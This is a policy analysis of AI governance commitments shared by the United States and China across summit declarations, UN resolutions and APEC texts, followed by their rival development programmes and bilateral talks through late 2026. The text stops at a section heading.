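No commitment scores 3 for precision, and the four that score 2 are all promises to meet or report. At Bletchley the governments looked forward to meeting again in 2024. In resolution 78/311 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report at its eightieth session, "within existing resources". The *APEC Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, published by APEC (2025), provides for annual progress reviews and a final review in 2030. In the *Digital and AI Ministerial Statement*, published by APEC (2026), the Chengdu ministers said their next meeting would be in Vietnam in 2027.

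The promises about development are easy to accept because only those who volunteer have to pay for them, and none of the six texts specifies a sum of money. Both UN resolutions call for technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which lets the owner of a technology refuse. The United States could therefore support the Chinese resolution without relaxing any export controls. The APEC leaders acknowledged one new institution, an Asia-Pacific AI Center, which South Korea alone will fund and run.

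The governments at Bletchley placed most of the responsibility for safety testing on the developers of the most advanced models. They promised to build their own policies, "collaborating as appropriate", and the phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in a fairly short document. Resolution 78/265 goes somewhat further. It encourages governments to promote measures for finding and testing risks before deployment, and it gives the review of automated decisions as an example of human oversight. But it covers only non-military AI, such as an algorithm that wrongly refuses someone a loan, and does not extend to an officer's choice of target.

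In the same resolution, which China co-sponsored, the Assembly calls on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. This is the only call in the six texts for governments to stop doing something, and it could be demanding. But nobody has the authority to decide which systems it covers, so every government can conclude that its own are acceptable.

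This pattern fits the view that rivals make only promises that require no sacrifice. It fits about as well with the view that they are competing for partners, because access to AI is the subject on which both powers want the support of third countries, and in 2024 each led a UN resolution and backed the other's. It fits less well with the idea that rivals cooperate on narrow shared dangers. Three of the texts contain a promise about misuse, but none of these promises mentions terrorists or weapons. The only private crime singled out is the online scam, about which the Chengdu ministers expressed "deep concern". Supporters of the shared-dangers view could fairly reply that they expect such cooperation in talks between two governments and never expected much from a forum of 21 or 193 members.

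### Where another reader might grade differently

The count depends on how strictly one reads the categories. Resolution 78/265 counts toward incident notification because it encourages ways for users and third parties to report vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents. None of the texts contains a promise that one government will tell another about an AI accident, so requiring notification between governments would lower that total from one to zero. The misuse row would also be empty if it required a promise that names non-state groups. The nearest phrase is "malicious actors", in the preamble to the same resolution.

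Only the New Delhi text names "sovereignty" as something to respect. The other five are counted for milder phrases with a similar effect, such as "national circumstances" in the Bletchley Declaration or the "different approaches" of APEC's members. A strict count would fall from six to one, and respecting different approaches is arguably a much smaller concession to China than respecting sovereignty.

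Two of the texts include safety testing. A looser count would add three more, but none of these promises to test models for danger. Resolution 78/311 lists "evaluation, testing" among the stages in the life of an AI system, the New Delhi text welcomes a shared collection of tools and benchmarks, and the Chengdu statements favour open-source projects with "strong security assurance". The phrases "human-centric" and "human-centered" are also not clear commitments to human control, because they may mean only that AI should benefit people.

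Obligation is easier to grade, although the APEC score is debatable. The first three texts score 1 because they carry no disclaimer. The APEC texts have no general disclaimer either, but APEC's members work on the basis of "voluntary, non-binding" principles, as their leaders repeated in the *Shenzhen Outlook*, which APEC (2026) adopted in November. That seems enough for a 0. The New Delhi grades are based on the revised draft of 10 February in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) quotes a sentence from the adopted declaration that matches the draft exactly, though other clauses may have changed.

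Most published counts of AI principles don't measure which commitments rival states have both signed. The best known, *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), coded 84 documents and found transparency in 73, justice and fairness in 68, and the avoidance of harm in 60, but no principle in all 84. It also found that documents often differed on what the same word meant and how to apply it. The documents were mostly guidelines from companies, public agencies and professional bodies, and more than a third came from the United States and Britain, so the paper gives little idea of what rival governments will accept together. It also predates all six texts in the table.

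### What each side would not sign

Texts that only one of the two powers joined give some idea of what the shared ones leave out.

At the second AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries, including the United States, and the European Union signed a statement on severe risks. They agreed to work towards thresholds at which risks would be severe unless someone reduced them. Their examples included a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons and a model that could evade human oversight. None of the six shared texts is as specific.

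China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign, and it is not known to have published its objections. It may not have wanted to be associated with the United States and its partners, the small group that had issued the leaders' declaration a day earlier. It may also have feared that thresholds written largely by others would later be used to judge Chinese models. Either motive is consistent with China having signed the Bletchley declaration six months earlier, which included no thresholds.

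The G7 had already gone into more detail in October 2023, when its Hiroshima process produced eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Companies that follow the code would test models before release, look for incidents and misuse afterwards, and share what they learn with governments and other companies. China is not a G7 member, so it was not asked to agree. That same month, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed "exclusive groups" which hold back other countries' AI. The phrase reads like a comment on groups such as the G7.

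In Paris in February 2025, about 60 governments and organisations, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. The American objection was nearly the opposite. In a speech warning against excessive regulation, Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States did not explain its objections clause by clause, so it is uncertain whether words such as "inclusive" and "sustainable" also put it off, as many reporters assumed.

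The leaders of the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They wanted the UN at the centre of global AI rules and stressed national sovereignty and every country's right to develop. Two months later, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the UN Security Council that the United States, which is not a BRICS member, rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

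Western coalitions wrote in more detail about testing, incidents and dangerous capabilities, while the coalition of Russia, China and their partners wrote more about sovereignty and the authority of the UN. The texts that both sides signed contain roughly what remains after removing the most contentious items from each list. Four texts are too few to prove this, and the G7 code addresses companies, which makes detail easier for governments to accept. Still, both sides had more specific ideas and left most of them out of the texts they signed together.

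### Why so many governments endorsed New Delhi

After the Paris summit, an AI declaration with both American and Chinese support looked unlikely. India was well placed to get one because it had joined the texts from Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and the BRICS summit. Even so, the New Delhi Declaration came out a day later than expected, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

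Sources disagree about how many endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Daily Sabah counted 86 countries and two international organisations, which explains why most early reports gave a figure of 88, although several described all 88 as countries. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gave 89 countries and the European Union. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, from an Indian information portal, gives a total of 91 countries and organisations. Late signatures would account for most of the difference.

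The list is long partly because the wording commits participants to little. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the February draft, which is about three pages long. Participants "take note" of the charter on access to AI, the network of scientific institutions and the principles on retraining workers, rather than adopt them. In UN practice, under a 2001 General Assembly decision, that phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval. A government could therefore endorse the whole declaration without approving of many of its initiatives.

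The draft also never uses "safe", "safety" or "risk", words that had caused trouble before. Where an earlier text might have referred to dangers, the participants note the importance of understanding "potential security aspects". The only reference to regulation is to "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". The United States could sign this without contradicting Vance's speech, and China could point to the line about national sovereignty.

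For most of the other endorsers, the main attraction was probably access. A government without a large AI industry has little to lose from a text that favours affordable computing, training and open-source applications, and signing might help it get some of these later. Signing also required almost nothing of any government. A high number of endorsers is therefore good evidence that governments want to be associated with wider access, but not that they have agreed to provide it.

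### Whether more signatures mean vaguer promises

The six shared texts do not clearly support the expectation that larger groups promise less. The counts here include only commitments with a precision of at least 1. APEC's 21 members made two in 2025 and three in 2026. The Bletchley group of 29 made three, and the New Delhi text contains none. The General Assembly, with 193 members, produced both the most detailed text, resolution 78/265 with six commitments, and one of the sparser ones, resolution 78/311 with two.

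The summits alone better fit the expectation that declarations with more signatories are vaguer. Seoul had slightly fewer signatories than Bletchley and was more specific, while Paris and New Delhi had many more and were vaguer. But the number of signatories may not be the only reason, because the later hosts also cared more about adoption and access, and a new American administration took office three weeks before Paris.

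Procedure may matter as much as numbers. A summit declaration lists its endorsers by name, so each government has to decide whether to be on the list. When the Assembly adopts a resolution without a vote, a government with mild objections can do nothing and the text still passes. Resolution 78/265 is also eight pages long, which leaves room to give every delegation the clauses it wants. The extra clauses add commitments and some precision, but they don't necessarily reflect a stronger intention to carry them out.

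### Whether development has replaced safety

The summits offer the fairest comparison of language over time, because the governments at each one had a similar task. The Bletchley Declaration uses the word "safety" a dozen times and warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced models, while the New Delhi draft does neither. Resolution 78/265 has "safe, secure and trustworthy" in its title, and by New Delhi the phrase had become "secure, trustworthy and robust". Britain and the United States had made the same change at home in 2025, when both removed "safety" from the names of their government AI testing institutes.

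Development commitments appear in the earlier declarations too. At Bletchley the governments welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI skills, and resolution 78/265 has a paragraph with seven points on assistance to them. After March 2024 the development clauses stayed but the safety clauses disappeared. Not all of this difference reflects a change of mind, because APEC is an economic forum whose leaders would probably not have written about catastrophic risk in 2023 either, and resolution 78/311 was about capacity building from the start.

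The timing suggests that the United States had more to do with the change than China. The Biden administration accepted all the shared texts with clauses on testing or human oversight, and the Trump administration has joined none of the texts in this group. China endorsed the Paris statement, which still called for AI to be "safe". But China had declined to sign the most detailed safety text, at Seoul, so it was not simply waiting for the Americans to return.

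Misuse returned to the shared texts in July 2026, when the Chengdu ministers acknowledged "the deliberate misuse of AI and other emerging technologies" and called for cooperation against it. Four months later APEC's leaders took up the same point in the *Shenzhen Outlook*. The English text refers to misuse of "digital and emerging technologies", but the Chinese version, *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (APEC, 2026), still names artificial intelligence in that sentence. The next paragraph of the Chinese text uses the literal equivalent of "digital and emerging technologies", so the difference is not just a translator's habit. Perhaps someone changed the English late in the negotiations and left the July wording in the Chinese. The leaders' separate statement on jobs (APEC, 2026) likewise mentions AI only in the names of earlier APEC documents.

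While the leaders avoided the word "safety" in English, the two most powerful, those of the United States and China, were discussing AI more directly with each other. The six multilateral texts contain nothing like the two countries' channel for AI incidents or their promise about military decisions, both from the autumn of 2026. Safety has become less prominent in declarations for large groups, but at the end of 2026 it was more prominent between the United States and China than at any time since the Geneva meeting.

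## Development, cyber capacity and the contest for partners

The texts that the United States and China share provide no money for their promises to poorer countries, so the two governments' separate programmes are a better guide to what each wants. So far each has built its own programme rather than sharing any of the work, which suggests that development is not simply common ground. A US Commerce Department official called the American programme part of "a race America has to win", according to NewKerala's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).

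### What capacity building consists of

Capacity building is help that lets another country use or develop a technology for itself. The simplest form is training for officials, engineers and teachers. Training is cheap, and the provider cannot take it back after falling out with the recipient, although the recipient may still lose trained people to emigration.

Computing power is much easier to withdraw. A provider may give credits for its own cloud service, which expire, or help build a local data centre, which needs spare parts and new chips every few years.

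Open models fall somewhere in between. A country can adapt one to a local language and keep it for good. Ng and Chan (2026) report in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* that many people in developing countries find Chinese open models appealing and often cheaper than American ones, most of which are closed. But running them still costs money. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). At one byte per parameter, it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, about as much as ten high-end AI chips hold. A ministry without such chips would have to rent them, quite possibly from a Chinese or American cloud company.

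Help with data can mean collecting speech in a neglected language or putting weather records into a usable form. Help with standards means agreeing on how to test AI systems and connect them to one another. A country that adopts a widely used standard can buy from any supplier that meets it, while a country that adopts one supplier's private standard may find that supplier hard to leave.

### Help with cyber defence

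Cyber capacity building is older than the current interest in AI and has a different purpose, to help countries defend their computer networks. Donors pay for emergency response teams, train staff to find intruders, advise on computer crime laws and run exercises. After criminals crippled Costa Rica's finance ministry and other agencies with ransomware in 2022, the United States promised the country $25 million for this kind of work. General AI training would not have helped much. Using AI to put more government services online may even give attackers more targets.

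In all six shared texts, states promise general help with AI, but the texts that mention cybersecurity mostly describe it as a quality AI systems should have. The clearest shared promise of help with cyber defence comes from a separate UN process. In July 2025 a working group that included the United States, China and Russia agreed by consensus to create a permanent forum on security in cyberspace, with a group devoted to capacity building.

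Cyber defence has a minor place in the two national programmes. Xi's new pledges of July 2026 do not include it. Companies in the American export programme must include security in what they sell, but that protects the product more than the buyer's other networks. The US Agency for International Development, which had run cyber projects in Ukraine and elsewhere, closed in July 2025. Some of the most valuable help in 2026 came from a company, Anthropic, which shared its Mythos model with selected organisations, but that help did not reach most developing countries.

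This gap is odd, because criminals who attack a hospital in a poor country can use the same tools elsewhere. If rivals cooperated mainly against shared dangers, cyber defence ought to be one of the first things they offered to third countries. But the work is sensitive, because a foreign team that secures a government's network learns how the network is built. Each power has reason to worry about the other's engineers doing this.

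### China's programme

In his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, Xi called for more help for developing countries and a larger voice for them in making rules. China then led UN resolution 78/311 and in September 2024 published a capacity-building plan, promising ten training programmes by the end of 2025. At the annual AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang offered to share China's "AI development experience and technological products", as LINE Today reported. The conference also produced a 13-point action plan on topics that included infrastructure, data, standards and safety.

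Li proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation at the same conference, but it won no formal approval that year, according to MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July 2026 governments signed an agreement to create it. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai.

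The agreement is therefore a treaty in all but name, but it is less certain whether it is in force. The ministry wrote that the signatories were "becoming founding members", and Xi said a day later that the organisation had "come into being". But the ministry was promising that same day to get the organisation working soon, according to a headline in *多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 每经网. The ministry did not say how many ratifications the agreement needs.

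The ministry counted 29 founders of WAICO. MITSMR Middle East lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, with ten African and 12 Asian countries. That makes 28, so China is presumably the 29th. Asia Times (2026) reported that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, which probably refers to the other founders and not to 28 separate deals. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. That brought the total to 37. China had said in June that anyone could join, but the United States has not signed.

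These announcements do not specify who will pay for WAICO. Its main functions are harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states. As a standing body, WAICO would score at least 1 for delegation on the earlier 0-to-3 scale. Its scores for obligation and precision depend on the treaty's wording, because a founding treaty can bind members to pay dues and attend meetings without committing them to anything on AI itself.

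At the Shanghai conference of July 2026, China also made its most specific offers. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, promised 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years. China would also set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system. Xi did not say how much money China would commit.

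The 5,000 places come to 1,000 a year. If China divided them equally among the roughly 130 developing countries in the UN's Group of 77, each would get seven or eight a year. That could help a regulator with a staff of ten, but it will not create an AI industry. A "place" could be anything from a year's course to an afternoon seminar.

In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. She notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies were not very successful, and says she will doubt this one until a broader range of countries joins. The eight later signatories broaden the membership slightly, but none has a large AI industry, so they strengthen WAICO's claim to speak for developing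 countries more than its power over technical standards.

### The American programme

The American programme began with something closer to aid. In September 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced a partnership with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Together they promised more than $100 million to give developing countries access to models and computing power, train people there and build local data sets.

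The Trump administration turned to exports. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for selling American hardware, models, software and standards to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance", and for countering Chinese influence in the bodies that set international standards. An executive order issued the same day created an export programme. In 2026 the administration began calling AI "super intelligence", or SI, and renamed the programme to match.

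Companies join consortia, and each consortium offers a package that covers everything from hardware and data to models, security and applications. By July 2026 the Commerce Department had received 78 applications, three times its estimate. It chose the first 33 consortia in November, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments and other customers from a "menu". The chosen companies get help from officials, faster export reviews and priority for federal financing. From 30 November a company could also apply for support for a single deal without offering a full package.

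Most of this support goes to the companies, and the recipient country is their customer. The country can still benefit, since a loan or a quicker export licence may decide whether a data centre gets built, and paying customers can demand a working product in a way that countries receiving free training cannot. But countries that cannot pay, or cannot borrow on reasonable terms, will get little from the programme. Officials also warned in July that the Commerce and State Departments were short of staff for the work.

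*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the government should use the programme as economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The problem of depth arises here again, because the 78 applications show that companies want official backing but not that the programme leads to new deals. A company would want that backing just as much for a sale it had already arranged.

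A second American effort concerns supply chains. In late 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of allies and partners, led by the State Department, that cooperates on the materials and equipment needed for AI. Ng and Chan name Japan, Britain, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India among its signatories. They quote George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, who thinks WAICO can be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica. In August 2026 the State Department added a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

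### Trump at APEC

Trump told APEC's leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful managing. Reports differ on what he said next. According to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on reporters travelling with the White House, he opposed "any form of robust regulation" and would not allow it to happen. The phrase is "globalist regulation" in the Turkish state news agency Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) and in CBS News's account, as cited in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Трамп пообещал заблокировать любое «глобалистское регулирование» ИИ* (2026).

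"Robust" and "globalist" sound alike, but "robust" would cover any strict rules, including a country's own, while "globalist" points to rules from international bodies. The "globalist" version is closer to what the White House had told the UN Security Council a year earlier. In both versions Trump also opposed anything that would "control" the technology, which includes global rules. He did not name a proposal he meant to block.

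His position is compatible with the promises of training and access in the shared texts, because those promises impose no controls. It fits less well with a complaint that the Chinese columnist Chen Xia made before the September summit. According to Asia Times, Chen thought Washington was using its talks with Beijing to push global rules that would keep other countries at a disadvantage. By November the American president opposed such rules altogether. He could still spread American standards through exports, because a country that buys a whole package of American hardware, models and security tools adopts many of the practices built into them.

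The American veto also has limits. The United States can keep a rule out of APEC's declarations, but it has no vote in WAICO. If WAICO's members agree on a standard, Trump can only try to persuade countries and companies not to use it.

At the same APEC meeting, Xi offered $20 million to support cooperation and set up new institutions. The money is also meant for clean energy and small businesses, among other things, so only part of it will go to AI.

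### What the two powers have delivered

| Programme | Promise | Known delivery by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American partnership with eight companies, 2024 | More than $100 million in all | No joint account of spending |
| China's capacity-building plan, 2024 | Ten training programmes by the end of 2025 | Some workshops, but no published total of people trained |
| American export programme, 2025 | No fixed amount | 33 packages chosen, no completed sale announced with them |
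| WAICO, 2026 | A permanent organisation | 37 signatures by the end of July, no published budget |
| China's Shanghai pledges, 2026 | 5,000 training places, centres with six groupings, weather warnings for 30 countries | Too early to judge |
| China's APEC pledge, 2026 | $20 million, only partly for AI | Too early to judge |

The two sums in the table are hard to compare. Part of the American figure was computing credits, which cost companies much less to provide than they charge for them. Much of the figure may also have come from projects the companies had already planned. China's offer is smaller but newer, and it is public money.

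China has been more specific about training people, and other governments can at least count its 5,000 places. It held workshops for foreign officials in Shanghai in 2024 and Beijing in 2025, but attendance is weak evidence of capacity. A better measure would be whether participants were still working on AI two years later, and neither government is known to publish such data.

Neither Xi's speech nor the American announcement of November specifies an amount of computing power, the resource many developing countries lack most. China's ministries released a further action plan with eight initiatives at the 2026 conference. Fudan University lists computing capacity among the plan's subjects, but the plan may not specify an amount either, and there is no public record yet of what it has provided.

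### Whether the rivalry helps the recipients

A country that two powers want as a partner could gain the way a seller does in an auction. Suppose one power would give up to 10 units of aid a year for the partnership, and the other up to 6. The first has to offer slightly more than 6, so the country gets about 6. If the second power loses interest, the first can offer almost nothing. The country's gain therefore depends on how much the less interested power wants it, and a small state that only one power cares about should expect little.

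The case for rivalry also rests on which states have a say in AI governance. Natorski points out that only a few states take part continuously in the main forums. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. WAICO gives Laos, Togo and Tanzania a seat in an organisation devoted to AI. Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, thinks China's offer to protect developing countries from exclusion appeals to their leaders because most of the world has no advanced AI laboratory. But she doubts that China would put its promises of diversity and equality above its own political preferences, and finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build its own language model.

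The timing of the offers is some evidence of a bidding contest, but weaker than it looks. China announced its capacity-building plan in September 2024 within days of the American partnership, and its action plan in July 2025 three days after the American one. But the 2024 announcements came in the week when leaders gather at the UN, and China released its action plan at the Shanghai conference, which takes place every July. Both governments might have said much the same things without a rival.

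The case against the rivalry is that it splits the rules, which would also reduce what recipients gain from the auction. Suppose the two powers' systems are incompatible and switching between them would cost the country 4 units. In the second year, the other power's offer of 6 would then be worth only 2, so the first power could keep its partner by offering slightly more than 2. If switching cost 6 or more, the first power could keep its partner without offering anything. A supplier that expects this may be generous at first to win the country, and a far-sighted government would ask for as much as it could at the start. Common standards would keep later offers high by making it less costly to switch.

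Schaefer sees the popularity of open models as a chance for China to make other countries dependent on its technology, even though nobody can take the models back. Engineers build applications around one family of models and learn its tools, and then they need the next version. This dependence is milder than relying on a foreign cloud service that can shut a customer out overnight, but it would still make switching expensive.

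Membership already reflects the split, since none of the countries named in these reports belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners also agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to a Financial Times report cited in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). American chip restrictions from that month limit what several countries can rent to Chinese companies, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), so some of them now have to turn away Chinese customers to keep American goodwill.

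Countries have joined different AI organisations, but this has not yet produced separate sets of rules. WAICO is not known to have adopted a technical standard, and a country can run a Chinese open model on American chips. Rival powers can also endorse the same declaration while competing through separate organisations, as China and Russia did when they endorsed the New Delhi Declaration alongside the United States only five months before founding WAICO without American participation.

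So far, the division is better documented than the benefit to partner countries. The evidence of division includes signed agreements, membership lists and an American president's promise to block global rules, while the evidence of help consists mostly of offers. That could change quickly if the 5,000 trainees turn up or the export programme finances data centres in countries that could not otherwise afford them. For now, the rivals agree on development mainly in the wording of the texts they share, and they mostly provide money, people and technology separately, each with its own partners in mind.

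## Agreements between two governments: the United States and China beside friendlier pairs

Three years of talks between the United States and China have produced no joint text on AI. The two governments publish separate accounts after each meeting, so readers have to compare them to see what was agreed. Based on that comparison, the firmest results are a 2024 statement about nuclear weapons and a September 2026 decision to create a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The evidence for the later promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is what one American official said on television.

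### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi first agreed to hold talks on AI at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. The White House wrote that the leaders saw a need for government talks to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. China's account listed a government dialogue on AI among the results but did not confine it to safety, so each government could bring its own agenda to the first meeting. Newspapers had predicted a pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons, but neither account contained one.

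American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American account described a "candid and constructive" exchange about risk and safety, in which the United States raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese account included a protest against American restrictions on Chinese AI and a call for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. On the same day, the United States announced it would double its tariff on Chinese semiconductors to 50 percent. The two accounts support Singer's explanation that the delegations had come to discuss different subjects.

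A second round would have been difficult even with better-matched delegations. In July 2024 Biden ended his re-election campaign, which gave Chinese officials a reason to wait for his successor. That month China also suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. There is no direct evidence that either event stopped the AI talks, but the suspension shows how easily a dispute over Taiwan can halt safety talks.

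When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments said, in nearly the same words, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and that the two countries should weigh the risks of military AI and develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner". Officials must have settled the wording outside the AI talks, which had not resumed.

### Beijing, New York and Washington

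Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and China's account of the meeting listed AI among several promising subjects for cooperation. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, they agreed to start new talks, and China announced the agreement first.

In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials believed the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That may help to justify the talks in Washington. But Chinese officials can read the article too, and a government has a reason to send people who will reveal little if the other side values the dialogue as a source of intelligence.

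Bessent said on 16 September that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks", Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Four days later, in Manhattan, he proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents. The talks left out export controls on chips, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

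Bessent afterwards called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). The Chinese account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) was cooler, describing the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Diplomats often use "candid" when the two sides have disagreed openly.

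China's Commerce Ministry called the New York talks the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That qualification makes the claim accurate, but it leaves out the earlier talks in Geneva. It also shows that different officials now run the talks. A report from the Chinese state broadcaster on the financial news site Wallstreetcn confirms that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the New York talks, whereas a foreign ministry official had led for China in 2024.

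Bessent and He are close enough to their presidents to get quick decisions, and the two governments went from Bessent's proposal to an announcement in five days. But AI now shares an agenda with tariffs and other trade issues, so negotiators can easily delay one subject to gain something on another. The New York meeting was the eighth round of trade consultations, and it also dealt with tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier truce.

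Washington announced first, publishing the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) at about 11:30 p.m. on Friday 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit. Beijing did not immediately comment, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). China's first official notice, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), followed about six hours later.

### Where the two accounts differ

The coordinated September texts differ in small ways. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that the White House said the next exchange would take place "by November", while the Chinese State Council said "in November". An October meeting would have fit only the American text.

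Washington also called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while Beijing called it the AI Dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not use the term. Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting in November paraphrased Trump as wanting more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", but used "artificial intelligence" when paraphrasing Xi. Chinese officials will apparently repeat the American term when they report an American's words, without adopting it themselves.

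The name could give an official an excuse not to make an awkward call. The Trump administration applies the term "superintelligence" to all AI, so an "SI incident" and an "AI incident" are probably the same thing. But in technical writing, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any human, so the official could argue that a fault in an ordinary system did not qualify.

China's published list of results from the Washington summit has eight items, including the AI dialogue. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) gives two pandas for the Atlanta zoo as another. The planned memorandum on military crises appears separately from these eight items, as something the armed forces had agreed to sign "as soon as possible". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the title *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*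 (2026), which does not contain the word "agreement". Wu noted that the Chinese statement was one page long and had few details.

The governments also see the purpose of the dialogue differently. On 28 September a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether talks between the two countries would be enough to govern AI worldwide. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said China was willing to keep talking but wanted the UN to remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Bessent put more weight on the two powers. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said the dialogue would help show how two nations could reconcile competition with "the responsibilities of leadership". China has good reason to avoid talking about leadership in this way, because China is asking developing countries to join an organisation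 in which they would all have a say.

All these promises score 0 for obligation on the scale used earlier, because the two governments have never approved a shared text. The promises can be distinguished more finely by whether each government has put them in writing. This is a poor measure of depth, but a government finds it harder to deny words it has published, and its officials can treat those words as an instruction.

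| Promise or claim | American side | Chinese side | In writing on both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government talks on AI, Woodside, 2023 | Readout, limited to risk and safety | Readout, with no such limit | Yes, in different words |
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons, Lima, 2024 | Readout | Readout | Yes, in nearly the same words |
| Prudent development of military AI, Lima, 2024 | Readout | Readout | Yes, in nearly the same words |
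| New government talks on AI, Beijing, May 2026 | Officials' remarks | Announced first | Probably only by China |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits, Washington, September 2026 | Fact sheet | Published list | Yes, apart from the name and date |
| Channel for AI incidents, Washington, September 2026 | Fact sheet | Published list | Yes, apart from the name |
| Use of the term "super intelligence", September 2026 | Fact sheet | Not in the text | Only by the United States |
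| Exchange of methods for testing models, November 2026 | Bessent's prepared speech, as something he expected | No known statement | Only by the United States |
| Humans involved in military decisions, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent on television | A general remark by Xi about human control | No |

The last row is weaker than it would have been two years earlier. In Lima, China published a sentence on military AI that matched the American one, but Xinhua's account of Shenzhen has no such sentence. China may have objected to the content. Or the leaders may have discussed the idea without anyone having drafted a sentence beforehand, since nobody has reported a long negotiation between Trump and Xi on the subject. If Bessent described the conversation accurately, officials could still write it down at a later meeting.

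Bessent also said in the speech that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be close to what MacCarthy and Schonander recommended and more useful than another statement of principle. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. American officials can therefore describe how their laboratories test models, but they have little authority to promise that the testing will continue.

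### Whether the November round took place

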